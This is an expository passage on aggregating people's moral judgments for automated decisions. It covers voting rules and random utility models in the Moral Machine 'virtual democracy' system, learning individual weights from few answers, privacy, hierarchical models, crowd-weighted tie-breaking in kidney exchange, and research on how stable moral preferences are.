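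The new conditions cover cases that the 2018 argument does not, as an example with three voters shows. Suppose the voters rank three alternatives a, b, c; a, c, b; and c, b, a. Majorities and positions both put a first, c second and b last. But a does not swap-dominate b, because one voter holds the ranking c, b, a and nobody holds c, a, b. The 2018 argument therefore does not apply to a and b here, although a is clearly the stronger.

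Under each condition, a different family of rules agrees. When majority-dominance puts the alternatives in a consistent order, Fioravanti and colleagues show that the rules of Black, Dodgson, Young, Kemeny, Nanson, Fishburn and Schwartz, along with maximin, all select the alternatives that no other beats. Because majority preferences can form cycles, the rules other than Schwartz's do not always respect majority-dominance. Nanson's rule eliminates alternatives with below-average Borda scores and is not monotonic, so the 2018 theorem did not cover it. When position-dominance gives a consistent order, every rule that awards strictly fewer points for each lower position, such as Borda, selects the alternatives at the top of that order.

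The two families can still disagree. Suppose that of eleven voters, four rank a, b, c, two rank b, a, c, three rank b, c, a and two rank c, a, b. Majorities prefer a to b and a to c, each by six votes to five, so Copeland picks a. But b has more first places than a and is in more voters' top two, and Borda picks b by 14 points to 12. Each condition ranks all three alternatives without a cycle, but the two rankings have different winners.

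The families of rules agree again when one random utility model generates the profile. Fioravanti and colleagues extend the result from the two models of 2018 to models whose random variation follows an exponential-family distribution, such as the normal, Poisson, gamma or binomial. In all of these, one number per alternative determines the order for both conditions. The designer finds the alternative with the highest number, or the lowest for some distributions, and the rules that strictly respect either condition are stable.

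Fioravanti and colleagues think this helps designers justify what a machine does. Since so many rules select the same alternative, the designer can cite the good properties of all of them as reasons for the decision. But the rules are applied to the profile that the summary model generates, so those properties hold for that profile, which may differ from the voters' own.

### Three voters whom the average overrules

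Suppose three voters compare a and b. In the first two voters' models, a leads by one point, while in the third voter's model, b leads by three. The average difference is (1 + 1 − 3)/3 = −0.33, so b has the higher score in the summary model. The summary model predicts that 37% of voters prefer a.

The individual models predict that the first two voters each prefer *a* with probability 84% and that the third prefers it with probability 0.1%, for an average of 56%. Two of the three voters lean towards *a*, and a vote among their models elects it.

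With only two alternatives, all the rules in the theorem reduce to a simple majority. They all choose b from the summary model's profile and a from the mean profile of the three voters. Both results are consistent with the theorem, which guarantees that the rules choose the same alternative from the summary model's profile, but not that they would also choose it from the voters' mean profile.

The two methods disagree because Φ, the curve that turns a lead into a probability, flattens out at large leads. This limits the third voter's influence on the vote, as it limited Ben's, while in the average a lead of more than two points is enough to outweigh the other two voters. The methods agree where the curve is nearly straight. If all three leads are divided by ten, for example, the predicted share for a drops to 48.7%, so b wins the vote as well. When people choose almost at random, small differences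 in how often they choose each option show how strongly they lean, so a count of predicted votes reflects that strength, whereas it reflects only which side they are on when they are nearly certain.

### Whether an average of scores is still a vote

Researchers brought random utility models into social choice partly to account for strength of preference. Condorcet's statistical model of voting had been criticized for giving every comparison the same chance of error, whether the voter sees a wide gap between the alternatives or a narrow one. *Random Utility Theory for Social Choice* (Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia, 2012) describes random utility models as a response to that criticism.

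Averaging also serves a reasonable goal, the highest average benefit. Under that goal, a strong preference should be able to outweigh two weak ones, so the vote gets the example wrong. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) adopt this goal in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, which studies how developers train language models on people's comparisons. They prove that if each person supplies only one comparison, every method sometimes misses the best alternative, because the relationship between benefit and choice is not linear. If one person answered the same questions many times, a fitted model would recover that person's values up to a constant. The 2018 system learns a separate model for each voter, so with enough answers its average could in principle find an alternative that a vote would miss.

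That argument works only if the scores mean the same thing for everyone. Gölz and colleagues assume that each person's benefit from an alternative lies between zero and one, so one alternative can lead another by at most one point for any person. They also assume that everyone's choices follow the benefits equally closely. The 2018 system sets no limit on a lead, and it fixes the chance variation at ½ for every voter. If the spread of one voter's variation is actually half that of the others, that voter's fitted weights come out twice as large, even though the voter cares no more than anyone else. The third voter's three points, like Ben's large weight for red lights, may therefore reflect how consistently a voter chooses rather than how much the voter cares.

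Ordinary voting rules also count intensity, within limits. The Borda count gives more weight to a voter's preference for a over b if the voter ranks other alternatives between them, but the point gap between a and b is at most nine with ten alternatives and always one with two. In *Balancing Democracy*, Nitzan and Nitzan treat respect for majorities and recognition of intensity as conflicting principles. They measure how much each rule is expected to erode the principle it violates, and find less expected erosion under majority rule than under Borda, but more than under plurality.

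Averaging the weights is anonymous, since exchanging two voters changes nothing. But anonymity doesn't guarantee voters equal influence or limit how much influence one voter can have. If a vote is a procedure in which each person's ballot has a limited effect, the decisive step in the 2018 system, averaging, happens before any vote. The system is more accurately described as choosing the option with the highest average estimated score. That is a defensible way to decide, but it needs a justification other than a theorem about voting rules.

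### The measured loss and the proposed repair

Noothigattu and colleagues rely mainly on their measurements, in which the summary model and a Borda vote among sampled models disagreed in at most about one case in twenty. They call the loss from using the summary model surprisingly small. Kahng, Lee and colleagues, two of whom also co-wrote the 2018 paper, are more guarded in *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy* (2019). They write that the summary step makes the choice of voting rule a "nonissue", but with "possibly significant loss to accuracy". The choice does matter in systems that keep the individual models, like the one they discuss for food donations.

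The other proposed answer is to summarize the voters with a mixture of several models, but even two models can bring the old problems back. Suppose half the voters follow a model that nearly always produces the ranking x, u, v, y, w, and the other half follow one that nearly always produces y, w, x, u, v. These two rankings form the profile in which Borda's winner changed when two losers dropped out. A mixture of three such models can reproduce the nine-voter election in which plurality chose A and Borda chose B.

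A mixture need not slow the computation much under Borda or Copeland, because both rules depend only on the share of voters who prefer one alternative to the other in each pair. For example, a mixture of ten models requires 450 values of Φ to compare ten alternatives. However, the designer would again have to choose between Borda and Copeland.

How much the choice of voting rule matters depends on the number of alternatives. Alipour and Goyal study varied populations whose rankings follow the Plackett–Luce model, where each alternative gives a voter a benefit between zero and one. If voters prefer the best possible alternative to the worst 99.3% of the time, Borda and Copeland always secure at least about a fifth of the highest achievable average benefit. With 100 alternatives, plurality can secure only about a forty-ninth. These are worst cases, and for the handful of alternatives that a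 car faces, the same analysis does not show that plurality is clearly worse.

### The limits of any single weight vector

The summary model could instead be built by pooling everyone's comparisons and fitting one model to them. *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*, by Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia, tests this approach on alternatives without features, where each alternative gets its own score. Pooled fitting has some good properties. For example, an additional answer in favor of *a* never lowers *a*'s score relative to any other alternative. But it can overrule majorities. In one example, *a* beats *b* by three answers to two and beats *c* by three to two, while *b* beats *c* by ten to one. The fitted Thurstone–Mosteller model puts *b* first, because it has to raise *b* and lower *c* to account for the lopsided result. In a sample of three-alternative datasets where majorities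 gave a clear order, the fitted model departed from that order in 17.8% of them.

Scoring alternatives by their features can lead to a worse failure. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) prove in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that when one weight vector must represent many voters, the usual ways of fitting it to their pooled rankings can place b above a even when every voter prefers a. The plain average used in 2018 avoids this failure, because if a has the higher score in every voter's model, it also has the higher average score. But the average can still go against the majority, as the example of the three voters shows.

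Ge and colleagues also construct a rule that respects unanimous preferences and follows the majority order whenever some weight vector can produce it. The rule fills the ranking from the top, trying alternatives in order of their Copeland scores and accepting one only if some weight vector can put it in that place without overriding a unanimous preference. They give an example in which no weight vector can produce the majority order, even though every voter's ranking comes from a weight vector and the majority preferences form a consistent order.

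Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, measure how far a weight vector falls short in such cases. They add a separate correction to each alternative's weighted score and compute the smallest total correction that makes the scores respect unanimous preferences and consistent majorities. The corrections exist only for alternatives that people have already compared. New ones must be scored by the weights alone, so Nasipuri and colleagues also look for weights that need little correction and break few of these preferences. On a dataset of real judgments, their weights broke 16% fewer than a standard pooled fit did. A car can't use the corrections because nobody will have compared most of the alternatives it meets.

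## Learning one person's values from thirteen answers

Averaging weight vectors and voting among models both depend on how well each vector describes its voter. In the 2018 system, each model's 23 weights are estimated from about 14 answers, roughly one 13-dilemma session. Noothigattu and colleagues concede that so few comparisons may not produce truly accurate models. With so few, the log-likelihood may also have no peak for many voters.

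### More weights than answers

This example uses the same three features as the one with Ana, Ben and Chloe: deaths, children among the dead, and people on red among the dead. A new voter, Dan, has answered two questions. He would rather the car killed an adult crossing on red than a child crossing on green, and he would rather it killed one adult on green than two. Very different values fit these answers equally well.

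| Weight for each death | Each child | Each person on red | Probability of Dan's two answers | Predicted chance that Dan spares a child rather than an adult, both on green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | 0 | 71% | 84% |
| −1 | 0 | +1 | 71% | 50% |
| −1 | +1 | +2 | 71% | 16% |

Dan may care about children or about the law. He may even think a child's death is less bad than an adult's, if he cares enough about the law. Doubling any of the three weight vectors raises the probability of his answers to about 96%, and no weight vector fits them best.

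The same happens to any voter whose comparison vectors are linearly independent. A comparison vector is the feature list of the chosen alternative minus that of the rejected one, and vectors are linearly independent if none of them is a sum of multiples of the others. In that case, for any list of leads, some weight vector β produces exactly those leads. A β that makes every lead positive agrees with every answer, so there is again no best weight vector. This is true whatever the answers are, so even if a visitor answered 13 independent comparisons by tossing a coin, some weight vector would agree with all 13 answers.

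Thirteen comparisons also leave at least ten directions in which the 23 weights can change without affecting the probability of any answer. One of these directions never changes any score, because the total number of characters is the sum of the 20 separate counts, so adding one to the total's weight and subtracting one from every character's weight cancel out. Changes in the other directions alter the model's predictions for new dilemmas.

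Noothigattu and colleagues describe maximum likelihood with no penalty on large weights, and do not discuss voters for whom this method has no finite solution. These voters' weights depend on where the software starts its search and when it stops. This affects the average, in which larger weights count for more.

The fitted weights can still be useful when their size is arbitrary. In a simulation with 20 features and 30 comparisons per voter, the system found the right winner in 74.6% of cases, even though a counting theorem by Thomas Cover implies that some weight vector would perfectly fit even coin-toss answers about 97% of the time. The direction of the weights therefore carried information.

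### A limit on the size of the weights

*Privacy-preserving Crowd-guided AI Decision-making in Ethical Dilemmas* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2019) identifies this problem and requires the absolute values of a voter's weights to sum to at most B. A best weight vector then always exists, although several may tie. With B = 2, Dan's first two weight vectors tie for best, and the third is excluded because its absolute values sum to 4. If some weight vector fits all of a voter's answers, the absolute values of that voter's best weights sum to exactly B, so the voter's influence on the average no longer depends on where the software stops. In simulations, a B of about 2 or 3 worked best.

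Wang and colleagues need the constraint mainly for privacy. Moral preferences are sensitive, and someone who sees the averaged weights might be able to infer something about one person's answers. Differential privacy limits this risk. A randomized procedure Y is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one voter's answers and any set S of possible outputs,

P(Y(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(Y(D′) ∈ S).

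With ε = 0.1, changing one person's answers can make no result more than about 1.1 times as likely. Each voter's weights can move by at most 2B in total, so the average of N voters can move by at most 2B/N. Adding random noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 2B/(Nε) to each averaged weight gives the guarantee.

For the 1.3 million voters of the 2018 system, with B = 2 and ε = 0.1, the scale is about 0.00003, so protecting privacy would have almost no effect on the results. For the 200 voters in Wang and colleagues' real sample, it is 0.2, which could easily change the result of a close case.

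Voters who distrust whoever computes the average can add noise to their own weights before sending them, but the noise must have a scale of 2B/ε for each voter, no matter how many others take part. A weaker guarantee, which protects single answers instead of a voter's whole record, allows a less damaging method that adds noise to the function maximized during fitting. Both this method and adding noise to the average kept accuracy above 80% when ε exceeded 0.3 and above 90% when it exceeded 1, while adding noise to each voter's own weights was less accurate.

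### Using other people's answers

Limiting the size of Dan's weights keeps them finite but can't show whether he cares about children or the law. In *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018) use other people's answers to fill such gaps.

They first describe the characters by shared traits. Their list Θ has 24 entries, which cover the 20 character types and circumstances such as crossing on red, and it counts the characters a choice saves instead of those it kills. An 18-by-24 matrix A of zeros and ones converts this list into 18 traits, such as female, old and doctor. A voter with trait weights w gives an outcome the score w·(AΘ), and a logistic curve, similar in shape to Φ, turns the difference between two scores into a probability. An answer about a female doctor now also gives information about male doctors and other women,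 but 18 weights are still too many to learn from 13 answers.

The second part of the model treats the voters as members of a group. Each voter's weights come from a normal distribution,

wᵢ ~ Normal(w_g, Σ_g),

where w_g holds the group's average weights, and Σ_g, the covariance matrix, records how much members differ on each trait and which traits go together. Kim and colleagues expect, for example, that a culture that values infants highly will also value pregnant women highly. They estimate the individual weights, the group's averages and the covariances together. This is a hierarchical Bayesian model, because the group distribution serves as the starting assumption about each member and is itself learned from the members' answers.

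For a given group distribution, each voter now has a single best weight vector. Very large weights can't be the best, because the log-likelihood is never above zero, while the log of the normal density falls with the square of the distance from the group's average.

A simplified calculation shows how one answer can inform several weights. Suppose that in some group, the weights for infants and pregnant women each have a mean of 1 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.8. A voter has answered questions about infants only, and those answers alone suggest a weight of 2, with an error variance of 1. Because the two variances are equal, the estimate for infants is 1.5, halfway between the group mean and the weight suggested by the answers. The estimate for pregnant women also rises, from 1 to 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.4.

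### Predicting answers kept out of the fit

Kim and colleagues also ran the kind of test that the 2018 system lacked. They took the first 13 answers of 10,000 randomly chosen visitors and sampled groups of 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 people. For each group, they fitted the model to each member's first eight answers and predicted the other five. They compared the model with three simpler ones.

| Model | Weights describe | Separate weights for each person | Learned group distribution |
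|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark 1 | Characters and circumstances | No | No |
| Benchmark 2 | Traits | No | No |
| Benchmark 3 | Traits | Yes | No |
| Hierarchical model | Traits | Yes | Yes |

The hierarchical model and the two benchmarks with shared weights predicted better as the group grew. Benchmark 3 did not improve, because it doesn't use other people's answers to predict a person's judgments. Kim and colleagues attribute the gap between benchmarks 1 and 2 to the traits, the hierarchical model's lead over benchmark 2 to individual weights, and its lead over benchmark 3 to the use of data from the group.

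Benchmark 3 most resembles the learning step of the 2018 system, with the advantages of fewer weights and a prior that keeps them finite. Its flat results imply that another million voters would not make any single 2018 model more accurate, although the models' errors might cancel in the average. The groups in this test were random samples of the site's visitors, so pooling helped even among people who may not have shared a country or culture. But the test stopped at 128 people and did not examine whether better individual models lead to better collective decisions.

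The site also recorded how long people took to answer. Kim and colleagues compared these times with the model's certainty, measured as the distance of its predicted probability from one half, for 22,451 judgments by 1,727 American visitors. They discarded answers that took more than two minutes. On average, people answered faster when the model was more certain, which suggests that small differences in score correspond to choices people find hard. The model was fitted without response times, so this is partly independent evidence for it.

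Kim and colleagues propose adding response times to the learning step, where a quick answer would indicate a large difference in value. That could help separate caring a great deal from answering consistently, which the 2018 weights don't separate, although bored visitors also answer quickly.

### The pull toward the group

The group distribution moves every voter's estimate toward the group's average, and it moves the estimates for people with unusual values the furthest. Suppose the group's average lead for *a* over *b* is 1, with variance 1, and one voter's own answers suggest a lead of −0.6, with an error variance of 1. The combined estimate is 0.2, so in a vote among the models, this voter's model would choose *a*, although the voter's own answers favor *b*.

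Leaving out the group's data would not make the voter's model reliable. If the true lead is −0.6, an estimate with this much error has the wrong sign about 27% of the time. But these errors go in both directions and partly cancel across voters, while the pull toward the group shifts the estimates for everyone who disagrees with it in the same direction.

The effect of this pull toward the mean depends on the aggregation step. If all voters' answers are equally informative, the pulls cancel and the average of the weights does not change. A system that averages, like the one from 2018, is therefore less affected than one in which the individual models vote. The normal distribution also has a single peak, so it represents two opposed camps as one broad spread of opinion around a middle position that few people may hold.

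The pull weakens as a voter gives more answers. With four times as much information, the error variance for the voter in the example would be 0.25, the estimate would be −0.28, and the model would choose *b*. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) uses only Moral Machine respondents who gave between 100 and 500 answers, after screening out bots. This restriction removes most of the statistical problem, but the sample then represents people who completed the equivalent of about eight sessions or more rather than the public.

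Pooling also complicates the privacy calculation. Wang and colleagues could limit one person's effect on the average to 2B/N because each voter's weights depended only on that voter's answers. In a hierarchical model, one person's answers affect everyone's weights, so the amount of noise would have to be recalculated.

### One model for each country

Another way to get enough answers per model is to fit one model to a whole country. Chandak, Goel and Peters (2024), in *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*, do this with the Moral Machine data and use each country's model as a voter. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* keeps 137 countries after excluding those with fewer than 1,000 complete dilemmas and those whose fitted model matches less than half of its training data.

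Thousands of answers from a country can determine 24 weights well, but the country's model treats disagreement among its citizens as chance variation and assigns them all the same weights. When Kim and colleagues fitted their model to 99 Danes, the Danes differed visibly from one another and from the group's average. Giving each country one vote also gives a respondent from a small country more influence than one from a large country. That may be reasonable for an international standard, but a lack of data per person is a poor reason to choose it.

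### What a weighted sum leaves out

Collecting more answers can't fix a model that has the wrong form. In *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019) used 15.2 million judgments of dilemmas with pedestrians on both sides to find what weighted sums miss. Their starting model had 22 weights, one for each type of character plus penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally, and the weights were the same for everyone. They also trained a neural network with more than 3,000 parameters, which could learn complicated combinations of features.

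Researchers usually improve a simple model by examining the cases where its predictions are furthest from the data. In a large dataset, many of these cases are flukes. In one dilemma, 99.4% of 649 people apparently let the car kill four humans instead of a dog and three cats, although only 11% to 26% did so in 44 similar dilemmas. Agrawal and colleagues therefore looked for the largest gaps between the predictions of the simple model and those of the neural network, which smooth out such flukes. They call this scientific regret minimization because it focuses on errors that a better model could have avoided.

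The largest gaps came from dilemmas in which the car could stay on course and kill a person crossing illegally, or swerve and kill an animal crossing legally. In one of these, the simple model predicted that 70% of people would sacrifice the person, but only 30% of 2,541 respondents did. The model's penalties for crossing illegally and for swerving had together outweighed the difference in value between a human and an animal. A system using this model would have sacrificed the person, which most respondents rejected. Agrawal and colleagues added a rule that favors humans over animals, then repeated the process for the remaining gaps until the simple model predicted about as well as the network.

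Three of the patterns they found also appeared in preregistered experiments, for which they recruited 2,086 people:

- People chose to save a criminal over a dog less often than they saved other humans, by 11% to 28%.
- Crossing illegally counted less against a child alone than against a child with an adult. Three of the four differences that the researchers predicted were statistically significant.
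- With no crossing signal, people gave women and athletes in the car's path the benefit of the doubt, but treated men and large people there almost as if they were crossing illegally.

No weight vector over the 2018 features can express the second pattern. The error affects every voter's model in the same way, so averaging can't remove it.

The added rules raised accuracy on held-out dilemmas only from 75.6% to 76.8%, the same as the neural network's. A linear model is therefore adequate for most dilemmas, but it can fail badly on particular types. Adding the rules to individual models would also require estimating more weights for each voter from the same 13 answers. A sensible approach would use the pooled data to discover the rules and a hierarchical model to estimate how much each person cares about them.

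A model that makes the same prediction for everyone on a given dilemma can match at most 80.4% of the judgments, because the rest went against the majority. Goel, Das and Chopra (2026) reached a similar limit in *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making*. Their small transformer, the type of neural network used in language models, has 104,000 parameters and was 77% accurate on dilemmas it had not seen. The two results are only roughly comparable because theirs came from a different part of the data, with answers from people who had filled in the site's survey form.

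For a collective decision, however, a pooled model like this may be enough. Contradictory answers push its predictions toward the middle, so it estimates the share of respondents who would choose each outcome. The Borda and Copeland rules can be computed from those shares alone. A designer who wants a Borda winner could therefore skip the individual models and avoid having to learn each person's values from 13 answers. Individual models are still needed for plurality with more than two alternatives, for giving equal weight to voters who answered different numbers of questions, and for finding out whose views the decision overrides. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) also omits individual preferences and compares each language model with one set of average human preferences over nine factors.

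### Grouping situations instead of people

In *Morality is Contextual*, Morlat, Nahon and colleagues (2025) pool answers across similar situations. They wrote 300 short scenarios about six kinds of action, including euthanasia, stealing and lying out of self-interest, and asked 101 people to answer "blame", "neutral" or "support". In one scenario, a farmer shoots a stranger who is walking toward his barn late at night. About 59% supported the farmer, 24% were neutral and 18% blamed him.

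The COMETH system takes the scenarios for one kind of action and groups those that received similar mixtures of answers. It adds a new scenario to the closest group if the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their mixtures is below 0.12. Otherwise, it starts a new group. It also merges groups that become nearly identical. Each group is a moral context, in which people tend to judge the action similarly. A language model then lists features that distinguish the contexts, such as an armed attacker, and COMETH learns how much each feature counts. It can then place a scenario in a context from its description alone and predict the most common answer in that context.

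These predictions matched the majority's answer in about 60% of scenarios, compared with about 30% when the researchers asked language models directly. Random guessing among three answers would be right a third of the time, so the language models are a weak baseline. The percentages for the farmer are consistent with a sample of only 17 people. At that size, a share of 59% has a standard error of about 12 percentage points, so some scenarios may have ended up in different contexts by chance.

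## Kidney exchange: crowd weights used to break ties

Some patients who need a kidney have a friend or relative who would give them one but is medically incompatible. In a kidney exchange, such patients swap donors. Surgeons have to operate on everyone in a cycle of swaps at the same time, so that no donor can back out once their own patient has a kidney. Exchanges therefore typically cap cycles at two to four pairs. Finding the swaps that help the most patients is too hard to do by hand, so exchanges in the United States, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands use an algorithm.

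Often several solutions help the same number of patients. Suppose a patient with blood type A has a donor of type B, and two patients of type B each have a donor of type A. The first pair can swap with either of the others but not with both. Two patients get kidneys either way, and details of the software determine which type B patient keeps waiting. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, proposed breaking such ties with weights learned from the public's judgments.

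### Eight patient types and their weights

Freedman and colleagues first asked 100 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk which patient attributes a kidney policy morally ought and ought not to consider. Workers named age 80 times as something to consider, health-related behavior such as diet or drug use 53 times, general health 44 times, and dependents 18 times. The instructions had mentioned age as an example, which probably raised its count. The researchers kept the top three attributes and gave each one two values: 30 or 70 years old, one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and either no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission.

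That makes eight patient types. A further 289 workers, the voters in this system, each compared all 28 pairs of types, for a total of 8,092 answers. The researchers pooled the answers and fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each type i a positive weight pᵢ such that

P(a voter chooses type i over type j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ).

This is a random utility model in another notation. Setting pᵢ = e^μᵢ gives the Plackett–Luce model for two alternatives with scores μᵢ and μⱼ. Only the ratios of the weights matter, so the top type gets a weight of 1.

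| Age | Drinking | Other health | Share of its comparisons won | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Light | Healthy | 94% | 1 |
| 30 | Light | Skin cancer | 77% | 0.236 |
| 30 | Heavy | Healthy | 63% | 0.103 |
| 70 | Light | Healthy | 56% | 0.070 |
| 30 | Heavy | Skin cancer | 44% | 0.036 |
| 70 | Light | Skin cancer | 36% | 0.024 |
| 70 | Heavy | Healthy | 24% | 0.011 |
| 70 | Heavy | Skin cancer | 6% | 0.0028 |

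The model assigns a weight to each patient type as a whole rather than to each feature, so it doesn't have to assume that the features' effects add up. However, it can't assign a weight to a 50-year-old patient, because none of the types includes that age.

The matching algorithm then runs twice. The first run finds the largest number of patients, Q, that can receive a kidney, without using the weights. The second run picks the solution with the highest total weight among those that serve at least Q patients. Nobody in the survey had compared two patients of one type with three of another, so Freedman and colleagues thought it wrong to let the weights decide such cases.

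Twenty simulations of five years of daily matching tested the method. About 62% of patients found a match with or without the weights. The rate was about the same for every patient type without the weights, but with them the highest-weighted type found a match nearly twice as often as the lowest-weighted type. Almost all of the difference was in patient-donor pairs that are hard to match, either because the patient has blood type O and can only receive from type O donors, or because the donor has type AB and can only give to type AB patients.

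### One pooled model instead of ballots

Noothigattu and colleagues, who developed their system at the same time, point out that the kidney exchange system involves no voting. It uses a single model for all 289 respondents. Someone who favors older patients has no model of their own to vote for them, and their answers only slightly lower the weights of younger patient types. The model treats disagreement between respondents as chance variation, as the models of whole countries do.

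The result is still close to a vote. When every voter has compared every pair, a Bradley–Terry fit always ranks the types by the number of comparisons they won. If each voter's answers form a consistent ranking, that number is the Borda count, so this familiar voting rule would have put the eight types in the same order. The equivalence does not extend to the sizes of the weights.

### Why a 90% preference is not nine times the value

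If people choose a young patient over an old one 90% of the time, the formula gives the young patient nine times the weight of the old one. Noothigattu and colleagues object that this does not make the young patient's life nine times as valuable to society. They say that treating the weights as benefits is arguably the system's main limitation.

The ratio of two weights shows how widely people agree, not how much they think is at stake. Suppose two patients are identical except that one would live a month longer after the transplant. If 99 people in 100 choose that patient, the weights are 99 to 1, although probably none of the 99 thinks a month matters that much. If people split evenly on a question they consider very important, the weights would be equal.

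Freedman and colleagues accept the point, noting that the top type's weight is more than four times the second type's, but that this doesn't make saving a patient of the top type four times as important. Without restrictions, the weights would let one healthy 30-year-old light drinker outweigh four others who differ only in having skin cancer in remission, or 361 patients of the bottom type. Using the weights only to break ties prevents this, because the second run can't reduce the number of patients served.

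The sizes of the weights can still decide between solutions that serve equally many patients. Suppose one solution serves a patient of the top type and one of the bottom type, while another serves two patients of the second type. Under the fitted weights, the first solution scores higher, 1.003 to 0.472. Freedman and colleagues also tried weights that keep the same order but fall in equal steps of 0.001 from one type to the next. Under those, the second solution scores higher, 1.998 to 1.993. In the simulations, the two sets of weights led to nearly identical match rates for every type, so conflicts of this kind seem to have had little effect overall. The simulations covered only one simulated pool of patients, and the result might not hold for another.

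Even using only the order of the weights can produce harsh results. The weights imply that about 60% of voters would choose a 30-year-old heavy drinker over a 70-year-old light drinker when both are otherwise healthy. In a tie between those two, the algorithm always chooses the younger patient, even though about 40% of voters would choose the older one. A lottery would treat them more evenly.

Freedman and colleagues present the system as a proof of concept and do not recommend using their weights in a real exchange. They would want patients, donors and surgeons to take part, and experts to explain, for instance, the outlook for someone whose skin cancer is in remission.

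### People who change their answers

Better-informed voters would not help much if their answers changed from one day to the next. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people to choose between kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons, six of which were repeated in every session with the patients and features in a different order. The researchers designed three of the six to be easy and three to divide opinion. They ran two studies and analyzed answers from 19 people in the first and 52 in the second.

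In the larger study, people departed from their own usual answer less than 1% of the time on two of the three easy comparisons, 1% on the third, and 12% to 14% on the divisive ones. This rate cannot exceed 50%, even for someone who answers at random. Only five of the 52 participants never changed an answer. On the divisive comparisons, people took longer over the answers that broke with their usual choice, which suggests that carelessness wasn't the reason. They changed their answers most often when their fitted weights gave the two patients similar scores.

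A random utility model predicts that, but it also assumes that each person's weights stay fixed. To test whether the weights change, Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session. Two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of all possible comparisons, while models of two different people agreed on about 73%. Models fitted to an artificial decision-maker that always followed the same rule agreed on about 89%, so limited data explains part of the disagreement. The researchers take the remaining gap as evidence that people change how they decide. But a person with fixed weights would also fall short of 89% if their answers varied by chance, as the artificial decision-maker's did not.

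In one of the divisive comparisons, patient A would gain 10 years of life and has an elderly dependent, while patient B would gain 20 years and has none. Respondents chose A in 52.9% of their answers. Boerstler and colleagues doubt that one can be confident in such a result when people change their minds this often. If supporters of both patients change their minds equally often, this narrows the majority without reversing it, but it could reverse the majority if A's supporters do so more often.

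*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, found much the same. Its 404 participants, who each completed at least three of five sessions, changed their answers to repeated questions 6% to 20% of the time on average. Models of the same person from different sessions also agreed less the further apart the sessions were, although the correlation was weak (−0.12). The researchers split people at the median on two measures, how steady their answers were and how steady their fitted models were. Neural networks trained on one person's answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people who were unsteady on both measures than for people who were steady on both. For the unsteady group, errors also tended to increase with the number of questions since training.

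The steadier people relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have been working out what they thought, in which case a system should learn from their later answers. Or they may have been tired, in which case the earlier answers are better. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't distinguish between these explanations using choices alone, and also need to ask people for their reasons.

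A system that picks its own questions would tend to ask about close calls, because they reveal the most about a person's weights. But people are also most likely to change their answers to these questions. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) therefore warns that the benefit of choosing questions this way depends on how much people's preferences and responses vary.

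### What people say about their reasons

For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 Americans in 2024 as they decided between kidney patients. Ten applied thresholds to a feature or treated it non-linearly in some other way. Some cared whether a patient had dependents but not how many. One explained that the suffering would be enormous whether one child lost a parent or two did. Others counted only young dependents, or ignored a two-year difference on the waiting list as too small to matter. In hard cases, some let a single feature decide, and others gave each patient points.

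Most interviewees said that adding up weights described well how they decided, but they couldn't say what the weights were. Four changed an earlier opinion, and six were unsure of their judgments. They also used the same feature for different reasons. Some held past drinking against a patient because it suggested that the new kidney would be damaged too, and others because they blamed the patient for the illness. A single weight for drinking combines these reasons, although only the first group should change their minds if the patient has since stopped. Twenty interviews are too few to show how common each way of reasoning is.

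A weighted sum predicts the choices well but misdescribes much of this reasoning. In *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025) built models that can learn thresholds and let one feature affect how another counts, and tested these models on the answers that Boerstler and colleagues had collected.

| Model fitted to each person | First study, 15 people | Second study, 40 people | Simulated people who use rules of thumb |
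|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum (logistic) | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Learned rules | 90% | 90% | 89% |

For one real participant, the learned rules showed that having any dependents mattered far more than having a second one, and that years of life gained counted only if the patient had no dependents. The weighted sum missed both patterns but was right 76% of the time, against 78% for the learned rules. As with the Moral Machine data, a weighted sum is good enough for predicting typical choices but less suitable for explaining a decision to a patient.

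### People who would rather flip a coin

The 289 voters had to pick one patient in every pair. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) tested what happens when people can decline to choose. They gave 15 kidney comparisons to two groups. The 60 people in one group had to pick a patient, while the 62 in the other could also leave the decision to a coin flip. The second group chose the coin flip in 275 of 930 answers, or 30%.

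Designers of a voting system might drop the coin-flip answers or count each one as half a vote for each patient. Neither method reproduces what people do when they have to choose. In the group that had to choose, the more popular patient received 83% of the votes. In the group that could opt for a coin flip, that patient's share was 89% without the coin-flip answers and 77% with them counted as half votes. The 83% figure fits if about 71% of the people who wanted a coin flip would have picked the more popular patient if they had to choose. Most of them were therefore probably not indifferent, so forcing a choice does reveal some information about their preferences.

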